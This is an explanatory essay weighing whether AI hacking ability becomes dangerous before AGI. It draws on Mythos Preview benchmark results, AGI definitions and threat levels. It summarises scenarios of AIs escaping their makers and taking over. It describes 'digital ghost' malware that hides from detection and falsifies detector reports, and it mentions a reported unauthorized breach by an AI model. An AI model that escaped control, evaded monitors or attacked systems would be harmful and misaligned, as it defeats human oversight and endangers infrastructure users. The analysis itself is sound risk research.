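# Will AI become a serious cyber threat before it reaches human-level general intelligence?

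## What would count as AGI and as a serious cyber threat

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Breaking into computers is one kind of intellectual work, and AI systems have recently become good at parts of it. AI that can find and exploit software flaws at scale could arrive before AGI, with it, or after it. Some people expect it before AGI, because they think a machine can learn to hack without learning much else, as chess programs learned to beat grandmasters. Others expect the two together, because hacking draws on the same reasoning, coding and planning as other skilled work. Still others think only an AGI could run the most dangerous attacks, so the most serious threat would come after AGI arrives.

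Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Some definitions settle the question without any evidence. The answer is "before" if AI-written scam emails count as a serious threat and AGI means a machine that outperforms every living expert, but "after" if the first chatbots were already AGI.

### The steps of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is working code, or a specially made input, that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the evidence on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the example of a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. After discovering the line, the attacker must still work out an input that corrupts the memory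 in a way that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's commands.

A working exploit lets an attacker take advantage of one vulnerability. The rest of the attack is the operation, in which the attacker gets into a network, spreads from machine to machine, avoids detection, and reaches a goal such as stealing files or halting a factory.

Skill at one step does not guarantee skill at the next, because the steps are different kinds of work. Discovery is a search that many copies of a model can split up by reading different parts of a program at once, and a false alarm wastes only about an hour of someone's time. Exploit writing is precise engineering, and the result is easy to check because the exploit either works or fails. An operation requires a long series of decisions on machines the attacker has never seen, and a single mistake that defenders notice can end the operation.

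Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026. The evidence of its progress is clearer for writing exploits than for discovering vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. On discovery, the startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a code library that people had already audited very heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

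The model did worse on whole operations than on either of these. It came close to the maximum score on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in which it must break into a target to retrieve a hidden "flag", and on CyberGym, where it must trigger a crash using a description of a past flaw. On CyScenarioBench, whose tasks run from start to finish, it completed 29.2% of runs. (Its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%.) Such a drop is less surprising because small error rates can compound over many steps. If an attack has twelve steps, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right and can't recover from errors, it completes the attack 0.9<sup>12</sup> of the time, or about 28%. Real operations do allow some recovery, so this calculation is only an illustration.

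Skill at one step also helps with others. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate partly to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves the flaw is real.

### Four levels of threat

"Cyber threat" covers everything from a better-worded scam to a collapse of the power supply, so it helps to split it into levels.

1. AI makes human attackers more productive. A fraud gang uses a chatbot to write convincing emails in a language that none of its members speaks. People still choose the victims and do the breaking in.
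2. AI finds and exploits unknown flaws at scale with little help. The defensive half of this is already visible in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave companies Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Epoch AI tracked 21 notable organisations and found that their count of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Heavier spending on the search may explain part of the rise. An attacker with the same model, writing exploits for each flaw instead of repairs, would be a level 2 threat.
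3. AI runs whole operations against defended targets. Somebody tells a model to obtain a company's customer records, and the model gets in, spreads, evades the security staff and copies the records out, with no person choosing the steps. TechSpot mentions an "unauthorized breach" of the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Sol. The breach belongs at this level if the model itself carried the attack from entry to goal.
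4. AI-driven attacks could cause a global catastrophe. An example would be attacks that cut off electricity, payments and hospital systems in many countries at once and keep them down for weeks.

A serious threat begins at level 2. Below that level, the number of competent human attackers still limits the harm, however much faster they work. At level 2 and above, the limit is mostly money for computing power, which is much easier to get than talent.

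The first three levels describe what AI can do, and an AI can have an ability for a while without doing damage. Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI judged that such a model would force everyone to repair software much faster if it became widely available. Level 4 depends on the world as well as on the AI. The same model might cause a catastrophe if it attacked neglected power stations, but only a few hours of disruption if they were well maintained.

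### The claims that AGI is already here

Several people declared in early 2026 that AGI had arrived. The most careful case was *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by four academics (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, it sorts the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. It argues that the best language models have met the lower two tiers, and that few humans meet the top one.

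In the same month the essay *AGI is Here* made a looser claim, calling Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 "minimum viable AGI" on the grounds that they can reason about new things, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). According to TechSpot, his interviewer had defined AGI as a system that can do your job, up to and including building a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang repeated the claim in September about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

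Whether current AI systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definitions, the claim held only under the one based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be decided under the economic family because evidence that machines were replacing workers was lacking. One person did all the scoring, so a second scorer might disagree on the details, but the basic result is hard to avoid when the definitions measure different things.

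By the definition in *AGI is Here*, AGI came first, in February 2026, about two months before Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. It could have come even earlier. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser recalls a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that AGI was already here. They argued that generality and level of skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good.

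That is a reasonable use of the word, but it gives little guidance about hacking. Chen and colleagues, for instance, do not require autonomy. In a passage quoted in the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent though it answered only when asked. A system that only answers when asked cannot run a level 3 operation. Other objections in that discussion matter less here. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without intelligence. That may well be true, but a working exploit does the same damage whether or not the system that produced it understood it.

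### Three stricter definitions

Three more demanding definitions leave something to find out.

Definition 1 is AI that can do most knowledge work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post of June 2026, sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It also separates the date when AI could do the work from the later date when employers use it, and counts only the earlier date as AGI. OpenAI similarly defines AGI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". ParrotRobot, in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, complains that a percentage of "all work" is hard to pin down, given that more than half the people in England once worked in agriculture. The share a machine can do depends on which year's jobs are counted.

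*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on psychology instead of jobs. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but the lasting finding is that their scores were uneven across domains. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

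With a profile like that, AI need not become "human-level" at any one moment, and a single skill can be years ahead of the average. The score doesn't include hacking, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how. A model could therefore be an elite hacker with a score of 57% or, at least on paper, score 100% and be no better at writing exploits than the typical well-educated adult, who cannot write one.

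Definition 2 is AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this a Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI, and forecasts it for 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, which replaces a company's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The researcher milestone affects whether a serious cyber threat would come before AGI, because once AI reaches it, AI can improve AI without people, and any ability still missing might follow quickly.

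Definition 2 is usually a higher bar than definition 1, but not necessarily, because a system could be excellent at AI research and bad at accounting.

Definition 3 is AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which Lifland and colleagues call Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Surveys of AI researchers have used a similar but stricter definition, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says that no human meets such a standard and that only a large group of top experts would. Chen and colleagues would therefore probably not call it AGI, as they complain that people confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

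### Which orders the definitions settle

Comparing the four threat levels with the three definitions of AGI shows where it is debatable which would come first. "Cannot come later" means that any AI that met the definition would already have reached the threat level.

| | Definition 1: most knowledge work | Definition 2: replaces the best AI researchers | Definition 3: beats top experts at virtually everything |
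|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: helps human attackers | Cannot come later | Cannot come later | Cannot come later |
| Level 2: finds and exploits flaws at scale | Open | Open | Cannot come later |
| Level 3: runs whole operations | Open | Open | Cannot come later |
| Level 4: could cause global catastrophe | Open | Open | Open |

An AI that met any of the definitions would easily satisfy the top row, because attackers do a lot of ordinary writing, coding and background reading, and the AI could help with some of it.

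Under definition 3, levels 2 and 3 follow almost as directly. Finding flaws, writing exploits and running operations are all intellectual tasks, so the experts that the AI beats include the top experts at these. The word "virtually" allows exceptions, but hacking would be an odd one given how good models already are at it.

Even an AI that outclasses every human hacker might not reach level 4, because it would also outclass every human defender. Whether attacks could then cause a catastrophe depends on who has the AI and how many of the world's security flaws people have fixed by then. A catastrophe could also come earlier, if a much weaker AI attacked badly protected infrastructure.

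Under definition 1, AGI could come before or after any threat level above level 1, because security research is a small part of knowledge work. An AI could do 90% of the jobs and still be unable to hack, or it could master hacking before it could do most office jobs. Under definition 2, AGI could logically come before level 2, but this seems unlikely in practice, because it is hard to picture a machine that writes all of an AI company's code but cannot spot a flaw in somebody else's. Even then, its owners could use it to build a specialised hacking system, so level 2 would probably follow soon. Staying hidden inside a hostile network has less in common with the skills that AI research teaches.

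Every cell allows for AI becoming a serious cyber threat before it reaches AGI. Where the definitions rule out any order, they rule out only the threat coming after AGI. The lead, meaning the time from AI reaching a threat level to reaching AGI, could still be anything from zero to many years.

A commenter under *AGI is Here* guesses that AI will become a serious cyber threat only shortly before it reaches human-level general intelligence. The comment sets separate thresholds for cybercrime, security, knowledge work and AI research. A model meets the cybercrime threshold if it can copy itself to another server and earn enough, perhaps by fraud, to pay for its own computing. The security threshold is met when enough copies can cooperate to match a hacker group or, in large numbers, a small state. The commenter suspects that all four thresholds are fairly close together because they depend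 on the same two missing abilities, long-range planning and continual learning. The cyber threat and general intelligence would arrive together only if this guess about shared requirements is correct.

### Time horizons

Comparing the growth of hacking ability with the growth of general ability requires a common unit. The usual choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. Suppose a model solves nearly all the tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes, half of those that take an hour, and almost none of those that take a day. Its time horizon at 50% success is one hour, even though the model itself may need only a few minutes for an hour-long task. Its horizon at 80% success is shorter, because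 it succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. A horizon *H* grows to *H* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> after *t* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. Small differences in *d* soon add up. If the horizons for hacking and general software work both start at one hour, and the first doubles every four months while the second doubles every six, then after a year the hacking horizon is eight hours and the software horizon is four.

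Using a horizon to predict when AGI will arrive is much less reliable. The AI Futures Project based its early forecasts on METR's series, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. Matching horizons to threat levels is also unreliable, because a model with a one-week horizon on hacking puzzles, which have no defenders looking for intruders, may do considerably worse on an actively defended network.

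## The case that dangerous hacking ability comes before AGI

Kaj Sotala gave an early version of this view in 2018. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* argued that an AI could cause a disaster without being superintelligent. In the usual story, a research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. Superintelligence matters in this story only because a superintelligent machine is assumed to have whatever abilities a takeover requires, so a machine with only those abilities would be just as dangerous.

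### A single dangerous ability

Sotala uses the term "crucial capability" for an ability that could make an AI dangerous even if it were unremarkable at everything else. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, because an AI could do major damage with them. An AI that is worse than people at most things is still dangerous if it surpasses them in a crucial capability, so the concept also answers the objection to superintelligence that intelligence is not a single quantity. Great harm may not even require unusual intelligence, since a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

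Sotala also set a lower threshold for disaster than the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written about a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the whole world. Sotala's "major strategic advantage" is a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI with a major advantage could still lose. In one of his scenarios, many developers build AIs that break out early because waiting would let a stronger rival act first. People eventually contain them, but only after catastrophic damage.

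An AI that gained this kind of advantage from hacking would be well within level 4. Hacking rarely kills people directly, so most of the ten million deaths would have to come from the loss of electricity, water, food or medical care.

Sotala argues that how good at hacking an AI must be to count as dangerous depends on the world's defences. He gives the example of biological weapons, where an attacker needs more skill when defences against outbreaks are better. The same is true of software. An AI that could attack only flaws with published fixes would be harmless if everyone installed the fixes the same day, but very harmful if many people never did. The date when AI becomes dangerous can therefore move without any change in the AI, becoming earlier when people connect badly protected machines to the internet and later when they fix them.

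This does not show that dangerous hacking ability comes before AGI. Sotala thought that crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence, but he warned about a "dumb" AGI, which has general intelligence but is not superhuman in every domain. For the danger to come before AGI, and not just before superintelligence, an AI must be able to hack without general intelligence.

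*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, sorts AI catastrophes by how capable the AI is. Narrow AI is good at one kind of task, "young" AI is slightly above human level and improves itself, and "mature" AI has already taken over the world. One catastrophe that they assign to narrow AI, and think other writers have neglected, is a computer virus with some AI in it. The virus would be primitive compared with an AGI, but it could still be superhuman in a few areas, such as searching for vulnerabilities or writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving an attacker access. It could also adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and persuade people to install it.

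Turchin and Denkenberger reserve the word "catastrophe" for human extinction or the end of civilisation, which is a higher bar than level 4. They concede that a virus affecting only one area, such as military systems or civilian infrastructure, would not be a catastrophe in this sense. A catastrophe would take many viruses at once, or a single one that could infect almost every computerised system and was designed to do as much damage as possible. The world would also have to depend on computers for power, transport and food, as it increasingly does.

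They add that defenders could cope with a gradual arrival, because antivirus companies would have time to prepare and people could switch off the most exposed systems. A sudden breakthrough or a synchronised surprise attack would take that time away. Anthropic was trying to keep the arrival gradual when it gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first. They also argue that the longer the world waits for superintelligence, the more dangerous hardware there will be for a narrow AI to attack.

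### Hacking as a game with rules

Neither of these works explains why a machine should be able to learn hacking in particular. The security technologist Bruce Schneier offered part of an explanation in *When AIs Start Hacking*, in April 2021. He said that his forecast required "no far-future science fiction technology". It did not assume intelligent androids, evil intent or a singularity, in which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow. Most of the hacks he had in mind did not need a major research breakthrough.

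Schneier uses "hacking" to mean exploiting loopholes in any system of rules, including tax law and financial markets. An AI can begin hacking such a system only if someone has written the rules in a form a computer can process, set a goal, and provided feedback on the AI's performance. Chess meets these conditions, but most human affairs do not, and he thought their ambiguity would protect them for a while. He thought the tax code was a likely early target because it is well specified and almost entirely digital.

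Software fits Schneier's conditions better than tax does. A program consists of formal rules, which the computer follows exactly, even where the programmers made mistakes. In a talk reported by Cybersecurity Dive (2021), Schneier said that once AI could discover new vulnerabilities in code, hackers could exploit them on a global scale, far beyond what people can do. But a software company could use the same AI to find and fix flaws before releasing a product. He therefore expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, after a dangerous transition while old, flawed systems are still in use.

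Readers of Schneier's essay raised two good objections. A game developer wrote that AIs had been finding holes in the rules of games for decades, and had won a strategy-game championship that way in 1981 and 1982, but that success in a formally defined game does not carry over to the real world. Another reader doubted that companies would use AI to check their products, given how little they check them now. The game developer's objection applies more to hacking a company's network than to hacking a program, because a program is close to a formal game, while a network includes staff who change their passwords, unplug machines and get suspicious.

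In 2022, *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the comparison with games much further. Its author had some experience of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without the code its programmers wrote. This is slow and difficult for people, but the author called it "a finite game" in which the attacker knows the goal, so somebody can write down the rules and train an AI to play. A follow-up post added that a simple yes-or-no check shows whether a hacking attempt worked, and that the reasons for a failure suggest what to try next.

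*Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* assumes that the resulting system has four abilities.

1. It finds, uses or creates vulnerabilities in any device it analyses, and gets around the controls on who may do what.
2. It steals encryption keys, passwords and other secrets without leaving traces.
3. It hides from every method of detection, which makes it a "digital ghost".
4. Nobody can remove it from a device once it is there.

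The follow-up divides such systems into two types. Type I finds vulnerabilities and produces exploits automatically, most likely on the attackers' own servers. Type II operates inside other people's computers, where it stays hidden and blocks attempts to remove it. In the terms used here, Type I is a level 2 threat and Type II is at least level 3. The author thinks Type II would reach level 4, as a first-strike weapon that could leave governments powerless. The first Type II system might also be the last, because it would already be in place to fight off later rivals.

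A commenter replied that even a very strong narrow system could not hide from everyone. It would have to fool all of the world's varied devices and intrusion-detection software, or stop news of a discovery from spreading. Its operator would also risk retaliation if anyone identified the source. The commenter thought the scenario fitted a fully general agent so strong that detection would not matter, but such an agent would also have escaped its creator's control.

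The author answered that there are at most thousands of detection setups, perhaps ten thousand, not millions. Software that controls a computer can also falsify what the detector on that computer reports, and the people reading the report usually believe it. This answer is good for a single machine but weaker for the whole world, because a separate device that records network traffic is outside the intruder's control, and one accurate report is enough to start a search. *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* suggests that outside checks could fail too if the ghost were already in every device. But it could get into every device only by going undetected along the way, which is the point in dispute. The commenter did accept that somebody could build a weapon of this kind, and compared it to Stuxnet, a sophisticated virus that attacked a specific industrial target.

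The author hoped for "one, two, or even five years" before such tools became broadly available to hackers. Five years from 2022 is 2027, which now looks like a good guess for Type I. It looks like a much weaker one for Type II, since the post gives reasons to think that perfect hiding and permanence are possible but no example of either.

### Testing the premises

Sotala worries about an AI that acts against its makers, whereas in the Hacker-AI posts a government uses the AI as a weapon. The second scenario assumes less, because people supply the motive. But in both, the argument that the danger comes early has much the same structure and rests on five premises.

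1. A computer can check automatically whether a hack has worked.
2. Practice is cheap and practically unlimited.
3. An attacker needs only one flaw.
4. Many people and governments want the ability.
5. Hacking requires no broad understanding of the world.

If all five claims are true, AI can become a dangerous hacker while still well short of AGI, but how well each one holds depends on the threat level.

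If software can reliably check whether an exploit works, an attacker can make up for a model's lack of skill with many attempts. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of writing a working exploit on each try. Over 500 independent tries, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. Without an automatic check, the attacker would have no quick way to find the five or so working exploits among the 500. The check can also serve as the reward in training, so that the model improves without a person grading its work.

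*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Thomas and Erin Ptacek, 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic uses the general-purpose model Claude to find flaws in software. He runs the model once for each file in a program, asking for a vulnerability report, and then has a fresh run verify that the flaw in each report is exploitable. Almost all the flaws that pass are real. Someone could write the scripts for this in 15 minutes. Carlini's team had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated, high-severity vulnerabilities. In a reply, *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), the security blogger Jericho agrees with the forecast that AI will drastically change this work.

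Failed attempts matter more on live networks because they can alert the defenders. If each try has a 1% chance of working and a 1% chance of alerting them, the attacker has only about an even chance of succeeding before anyone notices. Some kinds of success are also hard to check. An attacker can tell whether it has copied a file, but often can't tell whether somebody is watching. The Hacker-AI posts, which warn of such systems and propose ways to stop them, note that existing malware sends back no information about new detection tools and gets no automatic training in concealment. They predict that a Hacker-AI would have both, but don't show how it would get them. Automatic checking therefore strongly supports the case for level 2 and partly supports it for level 3. It hardly supports the case for level 4, because nobody can rehearse a global catastrophe and score the result.

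AI models can practise hacking without breaking into anything, because anyone can download a web browser and attack their own copy as often as they like. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) reports that in 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to look for bugs in a file, and much of the output was worthless. It says newer systems practise by trying an exploit, checking the result and improving it, until they have turned a crash into a complete attack. This undermines defences that work mainly by making an attacker's job tedious.

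The scarcity of skilled attackers has protected many products, though few people knew it. The Ptaceks explain that the best human attackers concentrated on browsers and phones, where a reliable exploit was worth most, and ignored duller targets such as routers, printers and databases. Regional banks and hospitals run those products, and repairing some of them means sending a person to push a button. When AI makes skilled attention abundant, attackers can target these products too.

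A hospital's network, with its staff and its odd local arrangements, is much harder to copy than a browser. Attackers can practise on a cyber range, which is a simulated network, but the simulation leaves out a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that results do not reliably carry over even from tests in which models read a program's source code to cases where attackers cannot see it. The Ptaceks expect this problem to disappear quickly, since models can also work directly from the compiled program. Easy practice therefore supports level 2 for any software an attacker can get hold of, but it supports level 3 only as far as the simulations resemble real targets.

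An attacker needs only one flaw to get in, so the defender must find and fix them all. Layers of defence reduce this advantage. A friend of the Ptaceks who works at a large technology company expects such layers to keep exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find. The Ptaceks reply that, for an AI, getting through four layers is the same problem four times over. That seems right as long as the AI can work offline and start again after each failure.

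Once an attacker is inside, the advantage shifts to the defenders, who need only one alarm to go off, while the intruder has to get past all of them. The commenter on *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* relied on this asymmetry. The premise therefore helps the case at level 2 and partly works against it at level 3. At level 4, its effect depends on how much of the world uses the same software. One flaw in a component that runs almost everywhere could produce the universal virus that Turchin and Denkenberger feared, whereas a flaw in one brand of pump could not.

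There is good evidence of strong demand for AI hacking tools. Criminals already buy ready-made ones in underground marketplaces, according to Bengio and colleagues. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that such tools are increasingly free and go far beyond those in the 2016 DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic hacking programs. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats fully autonomous military cyber weapons as inevitable. It argues that one could cause a catastrophe if its operators lost control, and urges governments to keep non-digital backups for essential services.

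Some government would probably pay for hacking ability at every level. Criminals have less use for level 4, because a gang that lives on ransoms needs victims who can still pay. But demand doesn't make a difficult capability possible to build. It also doesn't favour hacking over AGI, because the companies training general-purpose models are spending tens of billions of dollars, much of it to make the models better at writing software. That spending advances both AGI and hacking ability, which has so far come largely as a by-product.

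The most important of the five premises is that hacking does not require broad understanding. Without this premise, the other four would describe a task that only an AGI could do. It is largely true of finding flaws. Most vulnerabilities are variations on documented types, and the work consists of recognising the type and then working out whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw. None of this requires knowing what the program is for. The Hacker-AI posts go further, arguing that a fully automated attacker would not even need to know what the parts of a program mean, as long as it could test what they do.

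The Ptaceks give one reason for caution. The best vulnerability researcher they know agrees that AI will produce working exploits for nearly everything, but regards these as variations on well-known themes. Many advanced techniques have never been published, and AI may or may not rediscover them. If it doesn't, the very best human researchers would still have a role, but everyone else would not be much safer, because the Ptaceks say the flaws with the greatest impact tended to be the boring ones.

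The premise is much weaker for whole operations. Someone who breaks into a company needs knowledge of organisations and people to work out which of its thousands of files matter, which accounts belong to administrators, and what would look strange to the security staff. Level 4 seems to need even more of this knowledge, since an attacker trying to keep several countries' power systems down would have to anticipate how engineers and governments would respond. But a much cruder attack might do the same harm by luck, or because the defences were very poor, as Sotala's point about context implies.

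Together, the premises make a strong case that AI can reach level 2 without being an AGI under any of the three stricter definitions. Their case for level 3 is much weaker, and for level 4 they mostly show that catastrophe is possible in a badly defended world. Even the case for level 2 doesn't show that it will come before AGI. An ability that does not depend on AGI might still arrive after it if general ability grew quickly enough, and the work from 2018 to 2022 did not measure how fast either was growing.

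### Harm without AGI

Security professionals often make a simpler argument, which does not depend on how the technology will develop: AI is already helping attackers, so the harm has begun before AGI. The most authoritative source for this is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI. It also finds that ready-made tools have lowered the skill needed for an attack, and that AI has very likely contributed to the growth of phishing.

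*Attackers don't need AGI*, a newsletter from the security conference Black Hat MEA, takes its title from its interpretation of these findings. It argues that attackers need only tools that make their work cheaper and quicker, and that they can succeed if they are capable enough to find one weak link. It adds that nobody in the field is waiting for AGI before treating the threat as real.

This is hard to dispute as a description of level 1, but it does not establish a serious threat in the sense used here, which begins at level 2. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, partly because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. They judged AI's contribution to ransomware and data theft to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. So far, AI had mostly made existing methods faster and more widespread.

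Bengio and colleagues' evidence on levels 2 and 3 is mixed, and it ends before December 2025, several months before Mythos Preview. In the final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. Another system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people.

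They attribute that last gap to the length of an attack. On long operations, the AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. These mistakes don't come from a lack of security knowledge. An AI that stopped making them would be a better hacker, but it would probably also be better at almost every other job that takes more than a few hours.

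## The case that hacking ability rises together with general ability

People who hold the second view think hacking overlaps with ordinary skilled work at every step of an attack, not only in long operations. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out what happens when someone gives it strange input. To write an exploit, it has to plan several steps that depend on one another, run its code, see what went wrong and try again. A programmer fixing ordinary bugs does much the same. If this view is right, when AI hacking becomes dangerous depends on how quickly general-purpose models get better at reading code, reasoning and working for a long time without help.

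### Two thresholds on one curve

On this view, each threat level and each definition of AGI is a threshold on the same rising curve, and the lower threshold is reached first. Suppose general ability were a single score rising by 15 points a year, with level 2 at 60 points and AGI at 90. Level 2 would come two years before AGI. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the lead would shrink to one year, but the order would stay the same. Abilities that rise together can therefore reach their thresholds at different times. The commenter under *AGI is Here* who expected only a short lead was assuming that the thresholds are close.

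People who think hacking can be separated from general ability allow for an extra contribution from security training and purpose-built tools. If we call that contribution *s* and general ability *g*, then hacking ability is *h* = *g* + *s*. If *s* is always close to zero, AI reaches level 2 when *g* reaches 60. If *s* is 30, AI reaches level 2 when *g* is only 30, which is two years earlier at 15 points a year. Real ability isn't a single number, and *s* could be large for one step of an attack and small for the next, but most of the disagreement is about how large *s* is.

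### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

The main evidence for a small *s* comes from Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at security. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for these skills, which were a side effect of the model getting better at coding, reasoning and working on its own. They add that the same progress also makes the model better at repairing flaws.

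One of Anthropic's tests uses programs from OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each model gets one try at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand of these programs. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete hijack in which the attacker decides what the program does next. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused about 250 crashes in the lowest two tiers, one at tier 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten complete hijacks, all of fully patched programs. Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, but people had already tested this software heavily.

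Another test began with vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and got part of the way another 29 times.

These tests were Anthropic's own. Two academic benchmarks provided a better check in May 2026, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other open-source programs. The model gets two hours for each flaw, with some standard defences switched off. Both benchmarks give the model the flaw's location, so they measure skill at writing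 exploits, not at finding flaws.

The best evidence on whole operations comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second range that no model had solved before.

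| Test | What the number counts | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz programs | Complete hijacks, from about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox | Working exploits, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws that gave full control of V8, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Exploits using the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 (first version tested) | 16 | 22 |

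The improvement is enormous in the first four rows and modest in the last. The first four tests are all-or-nothing, while the last gives credit for partial progress. All-or-nothing tests exaggerate small gains, so the large jumps don't necessarily mean that Anthropic did something special for exploit writing. Suppose an exploit needs ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.006). If it improves to 90% per step, it succeeds in about 35%, so making each step 1.5 times as reliable raises the success rate almost sixtyfold.

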